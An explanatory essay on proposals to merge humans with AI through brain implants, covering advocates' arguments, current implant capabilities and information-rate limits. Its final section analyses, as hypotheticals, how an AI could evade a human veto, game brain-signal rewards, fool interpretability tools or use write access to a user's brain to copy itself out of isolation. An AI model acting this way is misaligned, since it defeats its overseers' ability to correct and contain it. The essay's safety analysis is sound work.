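# Competitive pressure to merge with AI, and whether merging could help alignment

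## What does merging with AI mean, and why is it proposed?

Merging with AI means joining people's brains to AI systems so closely that person and machine work as one. The idea's best-known advocates are technology executives, including Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Both were arguing for it in public by 2017. They hoped it would protect humanity from AI it could no longer control and keep people from becoming useless beside far more intelligent machines. Most advocates expect to use a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both.

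In the strict sense, merging with AI means coupling a human brain and an AI system so closely that the two think and act as one agent. Nobody has done this. Advocates also use the word for much looser arrangements, including some that anyone with a phone already has, and switching between the two senses causes much confusion.

### Why some people expect to lose control of AI

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. It is hard because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They set an objective and training finds an internal procedure that scores well on it, but the procedure may do so in ways nobody foresaw or wanted. Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge* makes this point about social media feeds, whose algorithms optimize for what their creators tell them to, but in ways no human could have worked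 out. Altman wrote that he found them very hard to resist. A feed optimized for attention does limited damage. The larger worry is a system much more capable than its makers whose objective is slightly wrong. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, since being corrected would keep it from reaching that objective.

People who expect AI to slip out of human control often argue from what intelligence has done for humans. In *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, a 2017 Wait But Why post based on conversations with Musk and the Neuralink team, Tim Urban writes that humans hold power over other animals because they are cleverer, and that much of the harm they do involves no hatred, since the animals are simply in the way. Musk draws the same comparison in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines*, saying that once one primate became much smarter than the rest, it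 pushed the gorillas and chimpanzees into small corners of the world. The analogy shows what a gap in intelligence can do, but not that an AI system would have aims of its own to put ahead of people's, which is a point much of the disagreement over AI risk is about.

Musk also fears that a small group of people might monopolize AI and use it to rule everyone else, which could happen even if the AI obeyed them. His argument for merging is meant to address both this danger and the "control problem", the question of how people can keep control of a system more intelligent than themselves.

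### What a brain-computer interface is

Some BCIs let a machine record neural activity (read access), and some let it change that activity (write access). Neuralink's first human recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down. *The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, describes his operation on 28 January 2024, in which a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that directs movement. Arbaugh now moves a cursor by thinking about where it should go, which uses read access. Write access has been used in everyday medicine for longer. Cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical pulses for deaf people, have worked this way for decades.

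They also differ in where the device sits. Electrodes beside the neurons pick up individual cells firing, but they require surgery, and scar tissue can dull the signal over time. Non-invasive devices stay outside the skull. The most common kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp but cannot distinguish single neurons through skin, fat and bone. Several companies want to avoid this trade-off. One of them, Subsense, is developing an interface that needs no surgery and uses nanoparticles taken in through the nose. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Kurzweil, a futurist, became an adviser to the company in September 2026.

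Nearly all current implants are medical, and some supporters of the technology want to keep it that way for now. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an MIT essay on AI and neural interfaces, argues only for clinically supervised devices, which can restore speech and movement to people who have lost them. It leaves out consumer gadgets and "speculative enhancement", and so leaves out merging with AI. Merging would be a form of cognitive enhancement, which means using a drug, device or other intervention to improve a healthy person's mental performance, and it would require far more capable hardware than today's implants.

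### Three roles for the technology, and many meanings of "merge"

BCIs could matter to the future of AI even without a merger. In *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, the philosopher Robert Long separates three roles for them, using a division from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

- **Enhancement.** A BCI might make people more intelligent, for instance by adding a new sense or supporting their thinking. This could help alignment indirectly, because the people working on it would be smarter.
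- **Merger.** Humans and AI systems would in some radical sense become one. Long names Musk and Altman as advocates.
- **Aid to alignment research.** Recordings of brain activity would give developers more and better data about what people think and value, and developers would use the data to train AI systems that remain entirely separate from the people recorded.

Long expects enhancement and merger to need both read and write access, along with breakthroughs in materials and surgery, whereas existing non-invasive readers might provide research data. Long also observes that merging seems quite unpopular among AI safety researchers as an alignment strategy, and that it is "not entirely clear" what its advocates mean by it.

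The complaint that "merging" is unclear is fair. Altman's essay uses the term most loosely. He writes that the merge began years ago, when phones started telling people what to do and search engines started deciding what they think. He adds that it could involve electrodes in the brain, or that everybody could become "really close friends with a chatbot". Musk similarly told Urban that phones already make people cyborgs, and that leaving the phone at home feels like a missing limb. In this loose sense, constant use of a chatbot counts as merging, though the person and the program clearly remain two agents.

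Devices that carry thoughts to a machine without speech or typing come closer to merging. In July 2026 the researcher Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a startup that trains models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines how the work might develop. In 2027 a headband guesses what its wearer wants from a coding assistant and passes the request along. By 2030 AI companies train their models to take in the encoded thoughts directly. The AI feels to its user like "a sixth sense and another limb" only in 2035, once the device can write to the brain as well as read from it. The 2027 headband is still a tool for giving instructions faster, while the 2035 device comes close to a merger in the strict sense, provided that the user and the AI are as unified as the user feels they are.

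### Musk's argument from symbiosis

In 2015, Musk told Urban that people should not build superintelligent AI at all. Two years later, after his warnings had no effect, he had decided to help develop it "in a way that's good". He came to the idea of merging after this change of mind, and his reasoning in Wait But Why is as follows.

Musk argues that AI will surpass human intelligence by a wide margin. If AI systems are separate from people, nobody can be sure that their goals will suit humanity, and the more an AI system is "other", "the more likely it is to turn on us". In his view, how separate it stays depends on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between brain and machine. People now send their thoughts to a computer by typing with two thumbs or speaking a few words, and if communication is too slow, the AI will simply "go by itself". A device with much higher bandwidth would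 close the gap. The AI would then relate to the cortex, where people reason and plan, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, the older part of the brain that produces hunger and fear. The device would also have to be available to everyone who wants one, so that billions of "human-AI symbiotes" decide about the future together and no government, company or dictator holds the intelligence alone. In a 2016 interview that Long quotes, Musk said there would be no evil dictator AI to worry about "because we are the AI collectively".

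Musk calls the interface a "digital tertiary layer" because it would be the brain's third layer, after the limbic system and the cortex. Much of Urban's post tries to explain this idea. Urban uses the term partly for the hardware, a new part of the brain that phones and laptops already supply in a weak form from outside the skull. He also uses it for the AI activity running through that hardware, which Musk expects its owner to feel as part of the self, just as people feel hunger as their own rather than their limbic system's. A merged person whose AI solved a problem would think "I got it", and would experience a disagreement with the AI as inner conflict. Urban admits that he has understood this only for brief moments, and that he is somewhere between believing it and taking Musk's word for it.

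The argument depends most on the step from bandwidth to shared aims. Musk supports that step with the comparison with the cortex but doesn't explain how it would work. When Urban objected that a computer would still think far faster than its human half, Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 in response to this concern. He told Axios that symbiosis was the company's long-term aim and was probably about a decade away. Its products so far are experimental medical implants, and Vance, who has visited the company dozens of times since 2018, calls these "the very early days".

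### Altman, Buterin and Ball

Altman argues for merging mainly as a way to avoid conflict, and says little about bandwidth. In Altman's view, two species will fight if both want to dominate the planet and only one can, and superhuman AI is coming unless humanity destroys itself first. People can either serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over to it) and fade away, or work out what a successful merge looks like. Altman calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because everyone would then be on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. The essay does not explain how an electrode or a friendly chatbot would create that care. It ends with a call for worldwide coordination, which Altman expected to be slow.

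Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, made a similar proposal from a more cautious starting point in "My techno-optimism", a late 2023 reply to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to Fortune (2023), Buterin endorsed much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but asked for more care with AI. The essay recommends much deeper cooperation between humans and computers. BCIs would be a natural first step because they would cut the loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later steps could include improving the brain through biology and eventually uploading minds to computers, though Buterin concedes that these stages "get weird". He wants a future that is both superintelligent and humane, in which people are more than household animals, as quoted by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. Musk had used the same image when he told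 Urban that those left behind would be like house cats, and that a house cat's life would be a good outcome.

Buterin's recent remarks have mostly concerned human agency. In February 2026, a developer described an AI agent that could earn money, improve itself and replicate on its own. Buterin replied that the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" would grow as AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, ForkLog reported. In May, he discussed human agency again, along with the risks of relying too much on AI, in a conversation published as *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026).

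In *Humanity's Next Leap*, the policy writer Dean Ball (2024) expects that every person will soon command the equivalent of a company of expert AI workers, at first ten and later a thousand. Ball worries more about how people will cope with a world that moves that fast than about whether AI will try to harm anyone, and writes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up". Ball suggests that a closer fusion with machines might change what human minds can do, as writing did by letting people look at their own thoughts. Ball treats the merge as a spectrum and concentrates on devices that need no surgery, including earphones, which already edit what their wearer hears and might one day carry EEG sensors.

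Ball is also the most candid of these writers about people who decline to merge. He considers merging a personal choice and distrusts early regulation of it, but he doubts that markets would leave people free to refuse, because those who merge are "likely to outcompete those who do not — perhaps comically so". He concludes that governments will probably have to protect people who opt out, and says this worries him most. Later in 2024 he was still promoting the technology in an interview, but with more modest examples, such as checking a schedule or turning off the lights by thought.

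### Merge Labs

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since co-founded a BCI company, Merge Labs, "in a personal capacity". On 15 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was joining the company's first funding round, which raised $252 million from investors including Bain Capital and Gabe Newell. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the size of OpenAI's share is unknown.

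The other founders are the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman. They explained their plan in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes detect only nearby neurons, while ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain. Merge Labs hopes to get more detail from ultrasound by adding proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect. The founders would not say how they would deliver the proteins. Gene therapy is the likely method, but no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Medical trials would come first, but the goal is a device safe and unobtrusive enough for as many people as possible. Blania expects the work to take many years.

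The reasons given for the company have little to do with the 2017 essay. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) presents BCIs as a "natural, human-centered way" to use AI and a more direct way for people to express what they want. It does not mention conflict between species, and it uses "safe" to describe the device. Blania told Core Memory that such a device matters as much as artificial general intelligence itself, because it would make that intelligence meaningful to people. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors as expecting that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

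### Two claims that come apart

In a 2017 speech in Dubai, Musk said that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (ITPro, *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with AI to survive*). These are separate problems, and the promise to solve each one depends on a different claim.

The safety claim, which Musk and Altman both make, is that merging makes AI safer, either because an AI system joined to a person will pursue that person's ends or because a world of merged people will be harder for a rogue system or a tyrant to take over. The left-behind claim is that people who do not merge will lose out. Sometimes they lose out to AI itself, as with Musk's house cats, or in the programme that the entrepreneur Trent McConaghy, a guest on The Jim Rutt Show's *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism*, calls a "pragmatic path to compete" with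 superintelligence. Sometimes they lose out to other people. According to an account reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), D. Scott Phoenix told the TED 2026 audience that each of them would hold out for a while but one day have a chip put in: "Someone you work with will get it first." These two versions differ because a device could give one office worker an edge over another and still leave both far behind AI.

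The left-behind claim does not depend on the safety claim. Ball argues for it while setting aside the question of hostile AI. *We have to Upgrade* goes further and argues that people would have to become superintelligent even if alignment were already solved, because bad people would otherwise command obedient and enormously powerful machines. The left-behind claim also does not support the safety claim. Suppose that lawyers with implants win more cases than lawyers without them, but the AI in the implants is no more faithful to its users than the same AI on a laptop. Lawyers would then want implants, but the AI would be as dangerous as before and would also have a channel into their brains.

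## How much can brain implants do today?

The claim that merging with AI would make it safer and the claim that people who don't merge will be left behind both assume a far better interface than any that exists. The best implants of late 2026 let some paralysed people move a cursor as fast as other people move a mouse, or turn their attempted speech into text at about half the speed of ordinary speech. Nobody has shown that an implant can improve a healthy person's thinking.

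### From a neuron to a cursor or a word

Neurons communicate by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a paralysed person tries to move, neurons in the motor cortex still fire, even though the command never reaches the muscles. An implant can record this activity. The threads of Neuralink's N1 implant carry more than 1,000 electrodes, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, and the surgical robot places them within microns of the neurons they are meant to record.

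To move a cursor, software counts the spikes at each electrode over a few hundredths of a second. A motor neuron tends to fire most for movement in one direction, so one cell may be busiest when the person tries to move right and another when the person tries to move up. During calibration the user watches a cursor and imagines moving it, and a program works out how each electrode's count changes with the intended direction. In the simplest kind of decoder, the cursor's horizontal speed is then a weighted sum of the counts:

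v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the spike count at an electrode and w is the weight assigned to that electrode during calibration. A second set of weights gives the vertical speed. The software repeats the sum many times a second, and the user watches the cursor and corrects its course.

Decoding speech takes more steps. The electrodes record from areas that control the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx while the person tries to say a sentence. A neural network converts the activity into a probability for each speech sound, moment by moment, and a language model then picks the most likely sequence of words. If the signal fits both "bat" and "pat" and the next words are "the dog", the language model will choose "pat". A synthesizer can read the result aloud. The system decodes attempts to speak rather than thoughts. A researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Brain implant helps woman with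 paralysis speak with her own voice again* explained that the team decodes activity from "after a thought has happened", when the person has already chosen the words.

### Why writing is harder than reading

A decoder can compensate for a poor recording by averaging over many electrodes, ignoring dead ones and using the regularities of English to fill gaps. Stimulation has no equivalent corrections. Current from an electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are near it, including cells that would never normally fire together, and the brain has to interpret the resulting activity. For most of the brain, nobody knows what pattern would convey a particular meaning.

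Sending signals into the nervous system works best where the neural code is simple. Cochlear implants succeed partly because the inner ear is laid out by pitch, so a few electrodes can each represent a band of frequencies. Implants for vision have been much less successful. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) reviews the electrode arrays that companies put into blind people's eyes to stimulate the cells leading to the optic nerve. After decades of effort, every recipient was still legally blind, and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

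Writing a skill into the brain would be harder still. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) argues that a pianist's ability depends on how that pianist's brain, muscles, hands and hearing have adjusted to one another through practice. The ability is therefore not stored in the cortex like a file that a machine could copy, and the same pattern of brain activity would not suit someone with different hands. Stimulation might speed up learning, and it has already improved control of a robotic arm by giving its user a sense of touch. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas, which advocates of merging would probably care about more than piano playing.

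### Who has an implant

Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). In November it had about 26, all with severe disabilities, according to Forlini's *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (2026). The company itself said "30+" that month when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, which it calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. A pivotal trial is the late-stage study that a company normally relies on when it asks to sell a device. LINK is open to people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The approval covers the trial, and the implant itself remains experimental, as Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

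Synchron, Neuralink's closest rival in the FDA process, has implanted its Stentrode in 15 people. Surgeons pass the device through a blood vessel to a vein beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. The signal is weaker, however, because the electrodes sit further from the neurons. Paradromics, a competitor, says its device carries 100 to 200 times as much information per second as Synchron has reported. Paradromics' top figure is over 200 bits per second, so Synchron's would be between one and two. But Paradromics measured its device before starting clinical trials, and its figure is for the hardware's capacity, which may be far more than a person could use to communicate.

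Approaches that might one day suit healthy people are at an earlier stage. Merge Labs, Altman's company, wants to combine ultrasound with proteins added to neurons. Ordinary ultrasound can track blood flow in the brain, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity. A protein that changed the echo when a neuron fired would give a more direct signal. The laboratory of Mikhail Shapiro, one of the founders, has made hollow protein shells that scatter sound and could serve this purpose. Merge Labs has not shown a working interface in a person. Oreskovic reports that Subsense, whose nanoparticles would enter through the nose, is still experimenting on mice, and that the headset it displayed in September was a non-working mock-up.

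### Speech, and how long a device lasts

Neuralink published its first speech results on 28 October 2026. In the first week of use, one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute, with a word error rate of 5.8% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words, according to *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. At that speed, the system gets a word wrong about every 14 seconds. The study, VOICE, is to enrol about six people, mainly to measure harm from the device or the surgery over 12 months.

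The result is impressive, but few details are public. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, notes that Neuralink has not published a full paper or said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. University teams reached similar speeds in 2023. A Stanford group reported 62 words a minute with a 23.8% error rate on a vocabulary of the same size, and a group at the University of California, San Francisco reported 78. Both used about 250 electrodes, a quarter of Neuralink's number. Comparisons across single patients are rough, but Neuralink's speed is plainly not four times higher. Accuracy has improved more clearly than speed since Stanford's study.

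The best evidence on implants in daily life comes from a man with ALS who used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis at home for 19 months. He used it for more than 3,800 hours, or over six hours a day, and produced more than 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that he works full time and can use the implant without researchers present. A single week of fast decoding is much weaker evidence that a person could depend on an implant.

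Nineteen months is a short time for something meant to become part of a person. Jiang lists poor long-term stability among the main limits of current recordings, and 江流川 describes weakening signals and frequent recalibration as continuing problems. In 2024 some of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain pulled out of the tissue, and Neuralink had to change its decoding software to recover the lost performance. Opening the skull also carries a risk of bleeding and infection. Someone who cannot speak may reasonably accept these problems and risks, but a healthy 30-year-old would be accepting them for a device that might need replacing several times in a lifetime and has no demonstrated benefit for healthy people.

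### Is bandwidth what holds people back?

Musk bases his argument for symbiosis on the premise that people think much faster than they can type or talk. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The estimate ignores variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key.

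An expert typist can type 120 words a minute, or two words a second. A word averages about five characters, and each character carries about one bit of information, because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. The typist therefore produces about 2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers do not seem to explain the figure. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. A champion did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second, with hardly any movement. Memorizing a shuffled pack of cards gives about 18 bits per second. The eyes deliver around a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of them. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer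 at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes it had, and that a telephone would work just as well.

Neuralink's speech result, 75 words a minute, can also be converted to bits per second. At six characters per word, including the space, and roughly one bit per character, it comes to about 7.5 bits per second. Zheng and Meister leave out the space, which lowers the figure to about 6. Ordinary speech, at 160 words a minute, carries about twice as much by either count.

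Devices that need no surgery are far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people pointed at targets more than ten times as fast with a mouse as with a non-implanted interface. *Symbiotic Brain-Machine Drawing via Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) describes a system that identifies one of ten targets every four seconds, so even with perfect accuracy it conveys at most log₂(10) ÷ 4, or 0.83 bits per second.

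| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with a non-implanted interface | 0.3–0.5 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Pointing with a mouse, same study | 4.8–6.4 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
| Neuralink speech at 75 words a minute | 6–7.5 | Calculated above |
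| Neuralink cursor, fastest users | Over 10 | Tesla North |
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Ordinary speech | 13–39 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |

These figures come from different tasks and methods, so small differences between them mean little. The range for speech is wide because the higher estimate makes less allowance for what a listener can guess from context. The average typist in a large Finnish study managed 51 words a minute, so Neuralink's participant was faster than most people at a keyboard. The comparison is still discouraging for a healthy person, because anyone who can talk can already dictate to a computer at twice the participant's speed.

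Several scientists have questioned what the 10-bit figure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that it excludes the unconscious signals that keep people upright or help them recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for telling an AI what one wants.

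Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in fast implants, accepts that human thought is limited to 10 to 50 bits per second. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he argues that implants must still record the brain in detail, just as a speed camera must photograph a number plate at high resolution even though the number takes only a few bytes to send. He adds that people value more than getting tasks done, since telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. Both points are good reasons to build better implants for disabled people, but they don't support the idea that healthy people have far more thoughts than they can express without an implant. Angle himself says the research upends stories of transcendence through BCIs.

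Jiang is more cautious about the limit, because every existing measurement comes from people using natural bodies and ordinary tools. A faster inner stream of plans might exist, though its speed would have to be measured. Even if it does, a device would have to distinguish what its user means to say from what they are silently reading, considering or suppressing. More electrodes would reveal more of these half-formed thoughts, but the user would still have to approve each one before it counted as their own. A fast link could therefore let an AI learn a great deal about a person without helping that person tell it things any faster.

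These measurements leave open one way around the limit. Zheng and Meister themselves estimate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour, so the parts of a brain exchange far more information with one another than the person ever expresses. If an AI could exchange signals with the cortex as another brain region does, the speed of deliberate choices would not limit how much information passed between them. This is close to what Musk means by a third layer. It would need dense write access and a brain able to learn from what the device wrote, and no experiment has come close to this.

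### Could a merger arrive in time?

Neuralink's timetable has slipped before. Starting in 2019, Musk predicted at least four times that human trials would begin soon, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Musk's brain implant company given human study approval*. The company applied to the FDA only in early 2022, and the agency rejected the application over safety concerns, including the implant's lithium battery. The FDA approved a human trial in May 2023, and Neuralink implanted its device in a person for the first time in January 2024.

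The pace has since picked up. Forlini reports that Neuralink went from seven patients to 26 in about a year, a 3.7-fold increase. If that rate continued from a base of 30, the company would reach a million people in about eight years and a billion around 2040. That assumption is generous, because brain surgery is harder to scale than software and Neuralink cannot yet sell the device. The LINK trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), an automated news summary. Chad Bouton, who runs another BCI company, told Forlini that the FDA might clear a first implant for patients in three or four years, or around 2030. People in the industry expect merging minds with machines to take decades.

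Forecast timelines for AI are much shorter. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. If he is right, such a system will probably exist before any company has permission to sell a brain implant for paralysis, let alone for enhancement. That system would not necessarily be able to overpower anyone, so merging could still come in time if it took many more years to build an AI that people could not control, or if governments slowed AI down.

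Supporters can reply that AI will speed up neurotechnology too. It already has, since modern speech decoders are AI systems, and better models can decode more from the same electrodes. AI might also design the proteins that Merge Labs needs, or find materials that scar the brain less. It could do less to shorten long-term testing, because learning whether an implant still works safely after ten years takes close to ten years, unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts it. Regulators could accept weaker evidence, but healthy people would then bear more of the risk.

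The reply also creates a problem for the claim that merging would keep AI under control. An AI that could compress decades of neuroscience into a few years would be very powerful, and people would have to trust it to design hardware for their own brains. They would therefore need to have it under control before they merged.

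## Would joining a brain to an AI make the AI safer?

Even if engineers solved the hardware problems, giving a healthy person a fast two-way link to a powerful AI system would not by itself make the system safe. Advocates of merging have at least four different arrangements in mind, and each works only if the AI already tells its user the truth or accepts correction, which is much of what alignment aims to achieve.

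Hardly anyone has written down how these arrangements would work. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), the blogger niplav reported asking for an explanation on the forum LessWrong and on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an AI research group, but getting no satisfactory answer. The most thorough case niplav found was Tim Urban's Neuralink post, which has much more on how a merger might feel than on how it would produce safety. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, likewise call the details of Musk's plan "much less clear" than his reasons for it. Niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, so the essay's arguments have to be judged on their merits alone. Several of them assume that the AI is a maximizer, a system that always takes whichever action scores highest on some fixed measure.

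Critics sometimes answer Musk by citing chapter 2 of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary, Bostrom argues there that brain implants are unlikely to produce superintelligence, because they carry health risks, the senses already bring information into the brain well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. These reasons concern capability, and an implant might make an AI easier or harder to control regardless of how much it adds to a person's intelligence. As niplav also points out, the chapter doesn't settle whether merged systems would be aligned.

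### A faster channel

The simplest kind of merger is a faster connection between a person and an AI that remain separate agents. The person supervises the AI by giving it instructions, checking its work and correcting mistakes. All of this now happens through fingers, eyes and speech, which are slow enough that the AI can do a great deal between corrections. With a faster link, the person would check more often and correct mistakes sooner, so the AI would stray less.

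A faster link to an AI makes it safer if the AI reports its activities honestly and acts on corrections. Someone who talks to an honest accountant once a year is safer than someone who talks to a swindler every day. Musk told Urban that an AI would go off by itself if people were too slow to talk to, but clients pay accountants to work alone. An AI's independence is dangerous when its aims are wrong, and a faster link does not change its aims.

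A person at a keyboard can probably do everything to an AI that a person with an implant could, niplav argues, including rating its answers and examining its internal workings. The implant speeds this up by some constant factor, which growth in the AI cancels. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day that are worth checking and its user can check 100. An implant that doubles the user's speed raises the share checked from 10% to 20%, but when the AI makes 2,000 decisions a day, the share falls back to 10%. An implant that makes people k times faster compensates for log₂(k) doublings of the AI's output, so even a tenfold gain would last for only 3.3 doublings. For a healthy person who can already talk, existing measurements of human output suggest a gain much smaller than tenfold.

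Speed might still allow supervision that is impractical today. A linked person could perhaps follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice signs of deception, such as one line of thought hidden inside another that looks harmless. But the person would need a tool to make the reasoning legible, and an AI that understood both the tool and its user could arrange its internal workings so that the tool displayed something manipulative. The example in niplav's essay is an AI that appears to be suffering because nobody will let it interact freely with the world. After weighing all this, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still preferred work on understanding neural networks directly. A modest increase seems right for a technology that would provide some extra time.

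### Brain signals as the measure of success

A closer coupling would make the user's brain part of the AI's objective. The AI would show the user several possible outcomes, the implant would record how desirable each one seems, and the AI would look for the actions most likely to bring about the one the user likes most. Developers would no longer have to write down what people want, since the AI could get that information from the people themselves.

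The AI picks the action it expects to produce the highest recorded signal, while the user wants the action with the highest expected value to them. These are the same action only if the signal tracks that value, and keeps tracking it while a capable AI searches for ways to raise the signal. For example, an AI might help a woman choose a care home for her father by describing several homes, reading her reactions and booking the one she likes best. It can get a strong reaction by finding an excellent home, or by describing a mediocre one in a reassuring way. With write access to her brain, it could ignore the homes and stimulate whatever cells produce the feeling of relief.

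Removing the AI's write access to the brain would prevent it from stimulating the brain to raise its score, but it could still raise the score with misleading reassurance. Avoiding that requires an AI that describes outcomes truthfully even when a misleading description would score higher. Such an AI is already aligned in an important respect, and that alignment did not come from the brain signal.

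The signal may also be a poor guide to what people value. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wants to quit has two strong motives, and nothing marks either one as what the smoker really values. According to niplav, the brain probably doesn't keep final goals separate from the habits and intermediate goals that serve them, at least not in a form that an AI could use. Bostrom raises a related difficulty when he explains why people could not download thoughts from one another. Each brain represents concepts in its own way, as *SRG 4* puts it, "without a standard format". A decoder would therefore need to be calibrated for each person, probably by matching brain activity to what that person says they feel. Any self-deception in those reports would then pass into the AI's objective.

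Knowing someone's values perfectly would still leave the harder part of alignment unsolved. In a 2023 forum thread, *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, one commenter argues that the difficulty lies in "making cognition aimable at all", not in getting AI to understand people. On this view, a developer with a complete and correct list of a user's values would still need a training method that reliably made the AI pursue them.

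More knowledge of the user can even make some AI designs less safe. Researchers have proposed AI systems that start out uncertain about what their user wants and treat the user's choices as evidence. Such a system has a reason to accept correction, because it learns from being corrected. A commenter on Long's post, *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, observes that this reason disappears once the system can predict the user accurately. With a lot of brain data, the system would reach that point sooner. If it could then predict what the user does but was wrong about what the user cares about, it would no longer treat the user's protests as new evidence.

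### A human who can overrule the AI

The human half of a merged system might hold a veto instead of shaping the AI's goals. The AI would propose actions and carry them out at its own speed, and the person could stop it with a thought when they noticed something going wrong. This sounds like the most robust arrangement, since it seems to work whatever the AI is trying to do.

It works for as long as the AI leaves the veto alone. Suppose a plan scores 100 on the AI's own measure, a veto would cut the score to 20, and the user vetoes such plans 30% of the time. The veto then costs the AI 0.3 × 80 = 24 points on average. If getting round the user costs 5 points, a maximizer will get round the user. More generally, it will do so whenever

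p × L > c

where p is the chance of a veto, L is what the AI would lose by one, and c is the cost of evading it. Evasion need not be dramatic. The AI could describe the plan so that nobody objects, divide it into steps that each look harmless, or run the risky part on another computer. This is why niplav concludes that a merger helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximizer.

The veto is most likely to work under the second condition. A system that pursues its goals less relentlessly might have little reason to evade its user, but the blogger is not satisfied that anyone has worked out precisely what such a system would be. A veto also helps when the system is too weak to evade it. For example, a paralysed person is safer if they can halt a robotic arm by thought. The veto becomes unreliable when the AI is capable enough to outmanoeuvre its user, which is the situation that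 led Musk to propose merging.

If the veto is inside the brain, a person might also trigger it unintentionally. Erler and Müller raise a similar concern about harmful commands, asking whether an "automatic" thought, one that a person barely controls, could set one off through a BCI. A device that responds to every moment of alarm will constantly interrupt the AI, but one that waits for a considered decision loses much of the speed that justified it, and people in a hurry may switch it off.

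### What write access would allow

Some safety plans would keep a powerful AI on an isolated computer, so that it could affect the world only through the people who talk to it. Giving the AI write access to a person's brain could defeat such a plan. niplav argues that the AI might take control of its user and have that person start copies of it on larger computers or give it access to factories.

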